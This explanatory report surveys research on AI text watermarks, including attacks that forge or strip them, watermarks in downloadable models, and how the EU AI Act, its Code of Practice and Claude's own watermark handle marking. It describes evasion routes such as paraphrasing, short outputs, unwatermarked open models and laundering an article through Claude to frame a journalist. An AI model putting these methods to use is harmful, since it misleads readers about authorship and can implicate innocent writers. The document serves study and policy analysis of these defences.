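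The main version of the test caught at least 91% of forgeries when given 3,000 tokens of text, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine watermarked texts as forged. With 500 tokens, it caught between 16% and 62%, depending on the watermark and the type of forgery. The provider can join several texts from one source to reach the longer length, so the test suits a propaganda campaign better than a single forged email. The December 2024 tests found similar clues in 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that a forger who adapts to the design might avoid leaving such clues.

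Forgery has also become possible with much less data. In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report a 62% success rate against one newer watermark after training on only 100 pairs of texts, compared with 6% for an earlier method trained on 10,000. The six watermark designs they tested did not include SynthID-Text.

A detector can also help forgers if its answers reveal too much. Luan and colleagues considered a service that lets a user work out whether individual words are green. With that access, all 1,000 of their forged texts passed detection under each of two designs, and 902 of 1,000 passed under SelfHash. Their own system hides the text from the provider, which is useful for a company checking confidential documents, but it also keeps the provider from noticing a suspicious series of related texts.

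### Newer designs and the problem of paraphrasing

Later tests confirm that paraphrasing is a more serious problem for SynthID-Text than swapping individual words. In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 200 watermarked and 200 human texts of 200 tokens each. After they replaced 70% of the words with synonyms, the detector still found 82% of the watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the human ones. After light paraphrasing, it found about 90% but wrongly flagged 23% of the human texts. When they inserted watermarked passages into ten times as much human writing, it flagged more than half of the human texts.

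*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), which examines whether a court could rely on a watermark, reports a much bleaker result. A research version of SynthID-Text detected the watermark in 59 texts, but in only one of them after paraphrasing. However, this version had detected only 20% of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing, and it wrongly flagged 5.4% of unwatermarked ones. Han and colleagues used the same software toolkit and detected the watermark in every unaltered text, so the 20% figure may reflect the settings more than the design. Neither study tested Google's own detector.

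Other watermarks share the weakness of Google's. Luan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, paraphrase texts with several of them, and none remained reliably detectable. In the 2024 study, paraphrasing with ChatGPT had removed SelfHash from at most 20% of long texts. Better paraphrasing may explain part of the change, though the watermark settings and the texts also differed. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on six families of watermark and found that ordinary rewriting is still a strong way to remove them. When text quality is taken into account, rewriting often removes green-list watermarks better than attacks that first learn the secret rule. Learning the rule is therefore useful today mainly for forgery.

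Several designers have tried to tie the watermark to features that survive rewording, such as meaning or grammar. Han and colleagues added a signal based on meaning to SynthID-Text, which improved its F1 score by an average of 11.1%. F1 combines the share of watermarked texts that a detector finds with the share of the texts it flags that are actually watermarked, and a perfect score is 1. *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability* (2025) presents a grammar-based design that scores 0.95 before paraphrasing and above 0.80 after heavy paraphrasing.

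These scores make the detectors look better than they are. In the tests by Han and colleagues, a detector with an F1 of 0.84 wrongly flagged 23% of human texts, because the researchers chose whichever threshold gave the best F1. A university could not use a detector with that many false positives. *SemField* (2026), which describes a newer watermark based on meaning, uses a stricter main measure, with a false positive rate of 1%, but that would still mean 10,000 wrongly flagged texts in a million written by humans.

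### Watermarks in models that anyone can download

SynthID-Text and ordinary green lists add a watermark as the model generates text. This works when a company runs the model on its own servers. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, users can run the model themselves and switch the watermark off. A lasting watermark therefore has to be built into the weights.

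In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, including Staab (2025), tested whether watermarks in open-source models survive the changes that users commonly make. Users may make these changes without wanting to remove the watermark, for example when they compress a model to fit on a laptop, train it further for a particular task (fine-tuning) or mix its weights with those of another model (merging).

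In one method, the developer trains the model to imitate a version of itself that has a green-list watermark. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector found 99% of the texts from the unaltered model and almost as many after compression. When the model was merged in equal parts with the unwatermarked original, detection fell to 50%. Full fine-tuning on general web text reduced it to 35%, and longer training reduced it to 22%. No other tested method survived this kind of fine-tuning either. Each setting was tested on only 100 texts, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

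Forgery matters less for these models because anyone who has a watermarked model can try to make it produce harmful text, which will carry a genuine watermark. The watermark can show which model wrote the text, but it is not good evidence that the developer was responsible.

In July 2026, Staab and colleagues addressed the problem of keeping watermarks detectable after models are merged, in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen et al., 2026). Merging is common, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. The researchers simulate merging at each training step by mixing the model with its unwatermarked original, and they train the model so that even the mixture produces watermarked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51, at a false positive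 rate of 1%. Before merging, the new model's watermark was about as easy to detect as a conventionally trained model's watermark.

In the same experiments, fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the new training and to 28–40% on other subjects. Merging two fine-tuned models restored some of the lost detection. The researchers tested only short chains of merges and only models with three and eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

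Other groups report improvements, also over weak earlier results. *OpenMarkX* (2025) kept a detection rate of 28% after the watermarked model was merged equally with the original, compared with at most 14% for competing designs. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) modifies only the model's final layer. It detects at least 99% of unaltered watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and its watermark survives paraphrasing and fine-tuning better than earlier ones for downloadable models.

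OpenStamp's detector measures how much more likely a text is under the watermarked model than under the original. Typical scores for unwatermarked text depend on who or what wrote it, so no single formula gives the false positive rate, as one does for green lists. The developer must also keep the original weights secret, because someone with both versions could work out the watermark. The method therefore cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public.

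## Can the EU marking duty and the 2023 US order rely on watermarks?

A text watermark can satisfy the EU marking duty even though a determined person can remove it, because the AI Act requires robustness only as far as technically feasible. Such a watermark is useful for disclosing ordinary AI use, much less useful for catching people who want to deceive, and weak as proof of who wrote a text. The 2023 US order relied on watermarks far less, since it directed officials to study them and did not require any company to use one.

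### What the researchers said about regulation

In March 2024, when news of the attack on green-list watermarks came out, Staab said that leading watermarks did not meet regulators' requirements, according to a paraphrase in MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*. The paraphrase does not specify which requirements Staab meant, although the passage is about the EU AI Act. The Act was not yet in force, and the guidance that now explains the word "robust" did not exist.

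Nikola Jovanović, first author of the attack paper, told the same reporter that watermarks were still the most promising way to detect AI-generated content, and that "if it's better than nothing, it is still useful." The advice about "exercising caution" before large-scale use came from Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, who did not take part in the research. In the paper, Jovanović and colleagues are optimistic about watermarks in the long run and want more robust designs before anyone deploys them, whereas the reporter's opening sentence calls watermarks useless.

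*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, October 2024), on which Staab was also a lead author, translates the AI Act into technical tests. It names watermarks as the state-of-the-art tool for the marking duty. Providers would give evaluators access to their detector, and the evaluators would measure how many watermarked texts it finds, how many other texts it wrongly flags and how many watermarked texts it still finds after paraphrasing. The framework does not include a forgery test, although Staab and Jovanović had demonstrated forgery earlier that year. The paper also states that its reading of the Act has no legal force.

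### What the US order asked for

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.5 required the Commerce Department to report on ways to track where content comes from, detect synthetic content, and label it, for example with watermarks. The department then had to write guidance, and the White House budget office had to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. These provisions did not require private companies to watermark anything, though OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet had voluntarily pledged to use watermarks.

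The order defined watermarking as embedding information that is "typically difficult to remove". Most text watermarks do not fit that description because paraphrasing can remove them, so standards based on the order would have had to address this early.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, published its report on synthetic content in November 2024. It surveys watermarks, metadata and detection software, and treats none as sufficient alone. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the budget office's guidance was due. The revocation ended a programme of government work but did not change companies' marking duties, because the order had never imposed any.

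The closest US counterpart to the EU duty is a state law, California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The disclosure duties that California passed in 2024 list only images, video and audio, so a company could comply with them without a text watermark. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards nevertheless describes the Californian law as covering text, and calls the two laws very similar, in her blog post on Article 50, *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026).

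### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning those who put a generative AI system on the EU market under their own name. They must mark its text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make the output detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Recital 133 lists watermarks among the possible techniques, along with metadata and logging, but the article itself does not mention them.

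The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a robust solution must withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks. Current text watermarks could not fully meet that standard because paraphrasing easily removes them. But the Commission interprets "technically feasible" as what a provider can do with currently available technology, and does not expect companies to adopt experimental research. It judges feasibility objectively, so a small company cannot use its limited resources as an excuse.

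A provider may therefore comply by using a watermark that anyone can remove by paraphrasing the text, as long as nothing better is available. Edwards reaches much the same conclusion. Even if Staab is right that leading watermarks were not robust, a provider using one today could still be within the law. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

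The Commission also excludes much text from the duty, including source code, very short outputs such as captions, and messages that only machines read. Grammar corrections and translations are exempt too, but summaries and substantial rewrites are not.

Article 50(4) places a separate duty on deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems. They must visibly disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For example, a newspaper can publish an election report drafted by a chatbot without a label if it edits the draft properly, though the chatbot's provider must still have marked the draft. This labelling duty does not depend on watermarks, but an authority could use them to look for unlabelled text.

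### Layers of marking in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns these general terms into specific commitments. The final version of the voluntary Code came out on 10 June 2026. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed it, according to the European Commission, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

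In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code. But the law firm Faegre Drinker warns in *EU AI Act* (2026) that signing is not a safe harbour, because national authorities can still investigate what a signatory does.

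The Code normally requires two layers of marking, provenance metadata and a watermark, because no single technique meets all four legal requirements. Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file. It is hard to forge without the provider's private key, but a screenshot or format change can remove it. A watermark is part of the content and is more likely to survive copying. The main metadata standard, C2PA, had over 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* describes adoption as uneven. Edwards reports that people have hacked C2PA on high-end phones.

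Plain text gets less protection, because it has nowhere to store metadata. These are the normal requirements in the Code by Bontcheva and colleagues:

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required | Public, if the public may see the content |
| Longer text in a file such as a PDF | Required | Required | Public, if the public may see the content |
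| Plain text above 200 tokens | Not possible | Required | Provider may restrict it to verified experts |
| Plain text below 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required | None needed |

Two hundred tokens is about 150 English words, so many product reviews and social media posts fall below the limit. When someone copies a longer article from a PDF into an email, the text loses its metadata and keeps only the watermark.

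Providers may also log their output and later check whether a text matches it, but the Code does not accept logging alone. A log could help expose a forged watermark, because the provider would have no record of producing the text. But the Code gives users control over what the provider logs, so a missing record would not prove forgery. Storing people's texts also creates its own privacy risk, and a paraphrased text no longer matches the stored copy.

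### Robustness, testing and detectors

Bontcheva and colleagues list paraphrasing, word substitution and repeated translation among the "typical processing operations" that a signatory's marks must withstand. Separately from these operations, they address attackers who remove or copy marks, and ask providers to test whether someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where a text came from. That covers forgery, which COMPL-AI left out. All these commitments apply only as far as is technically feasible, which weakens them considerably for paraphrased text.

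The Code also doesn't set a pass mark. Signatories must measure error rates on texts of different lengths and kinds, but they may use their own benchmarks until common ones exist, and they don't have to involve outside experts. A provider could set its detector to catch more watermarked texts but also wrongly flag more unwatermarked ones, and its results would look better than a more cautious competitor's. A shared test like COMPL-AI, with a fixed false positive rate and a standard paraphrasing model, would make results comparable.

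The Code's signatories must provide a free detector, though smaller providers may charge heavy users, and must give authorities, journalists, researchers and schools unlimited use. The Code allows results to show what share of a text is AI-generated and where those passages are, but such detail can help forgers. Restricting access to verified experts is therefore sensible, even though it prevents ordinary readers from checking a text themselves.

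The privacy rules also make forgery harder to catch. Staab co-developed a test for forged watermarks, but it needs long samples, and the Code requires a provider to delete each submitted text immediately after checking it. An investigator would therefore have to collect the suspicious texts and submit them together.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the AI Act. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, described in Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A secret key replaces ordinary random numbers when the model picks a word. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi can later recognise the sequence.

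The watermark only works where the model can choose between several suitable words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so that word can't carry the watermark. Factual passages and computer code offer fewer such choices than an essay, so they carry less of the watermark.

By early December the watermark covered Anthropic's current models and many older ones. It applies worldwide because Anthropic has no lasting way to limit it to the EU. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older models may not apply it reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. The transition period for those models has ended. Anthropic might struggle to argue that a fix is infeasible, since the warning doesn't cover its newer models, though the Commission considers feasibility within each system's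 own architecture.

Anthropic acknowledges that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can make the watermark undetectable. The watermark can also appear on text that a person wrote and Claude only translated or substantially edited. The EU guidelines exempt translations, but Anthropic marks them anyway because Claude chooses every word. Edwards considers this lawful because an exemption from a duty to mark does not forbid marking. Some fiction writers fear for their reputations because readers may take the mark to mean that Claude wrote the whole book.

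Staab and SRI Lab have not published a test of Claude's watermark. The closest evidence is the lab's December 2024 test of SynthID-Text, in which the watermark was fairly hard to forge and easy to remove. How far those results apply to Claude's watermark depends partly on how many preceding words it uses, and Anthropic says only "a few".

A developer, Guillaume Meyer, has already released a tool that Meyer says removes Claude's watermark. Edwards argues that this does not breach the AI Act, whose marking duty applies only to providers, though it might breach Anthropic's terms of service. Edwards also argues that the tool does not put Anthropic in breach of the Act, as long as the company takes state-of-the-art precautions.

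### Routine disclosure

The marking duty works for people who are not trying to hide their use of AI. If someone copies a long chatbot answer onto a website unchanged, the text keeps its watermark, and a detector will probably find it.

Most readers can't yet check text for a watermark. Claude's text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, media and researchers, and for some businesses with marking duties of their own. For files, anyone can read the metadata with Anthropic's free tool. Claude's detector can't detect watermarks in text from other companies' models, which use a different key or method.

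Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They may use a signpost, a publicly readable signal in the content that shows which detector to use. In plain text, anyone trying to strip the marks could also check whether the signpost was still there. Signatories may also use a shared service that queries several providers' detectors. Social media platforms could use such a service to label posts automatically, but the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks and make them identifiable.

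### Deliberate deception

Someone who wants to pass off AI text as human can get round the duty by paraphrasing the text, keeping it under 200 tokens or using a downloadable model with the watermark switched off. Edwards expects ordinary people to comply with marking and unscrupulous people to evade it, as happened with mandatory labels on spam.

Wider adoption of watermarks would close one of these routes. A person can remove Claude's watermark by asking another company's chatbot to rewrite the text. Once that company also watermarks its output, the rewritten text will carry its mark. The person would then need to find a model without a watermark, which is fairly easy but takes more effort than switching chatbots. The duty may help catch some careless spammers and students, but it offers little protection against a propaganda operation that runs its own model.

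### Proof of authorship

A watermark is least suitable for proving who wrote a text. Anthropic accepts that its mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The mark also does not identify the user, and the Commission's guidelines rule out processing information about the creator for marking purposes.

Anyone who wants to discredit a journalist can now ask Claude to paraphrase an article, then circulate the watermarked paraphrase as the original. In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues had to learn the secret watermarking rule before they could add a watermark to an existing article. Forging a watermark this way is still necessary for texts that Claude would refuse to write.

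False positives add to the problem. Suppose a university checks 2,000 essays, of which 100 come unchanged from Claude. A detector that finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 95 copied essays and 19 honest ones, so one in six accused students would be innocent. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would flag only about two honest essays, but the Code does not set a rate.

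Edwards expects lawyers to use watermarks as evidence when that helps their clients and to cite removal tools when it does not. Under the Code, anyone with access to a detector can download a digitally signed copy of its result, which may look persuasive in court. The signature proves only that the detector gave that result for that text, not that the result was right or that the accused person had the model write the text.
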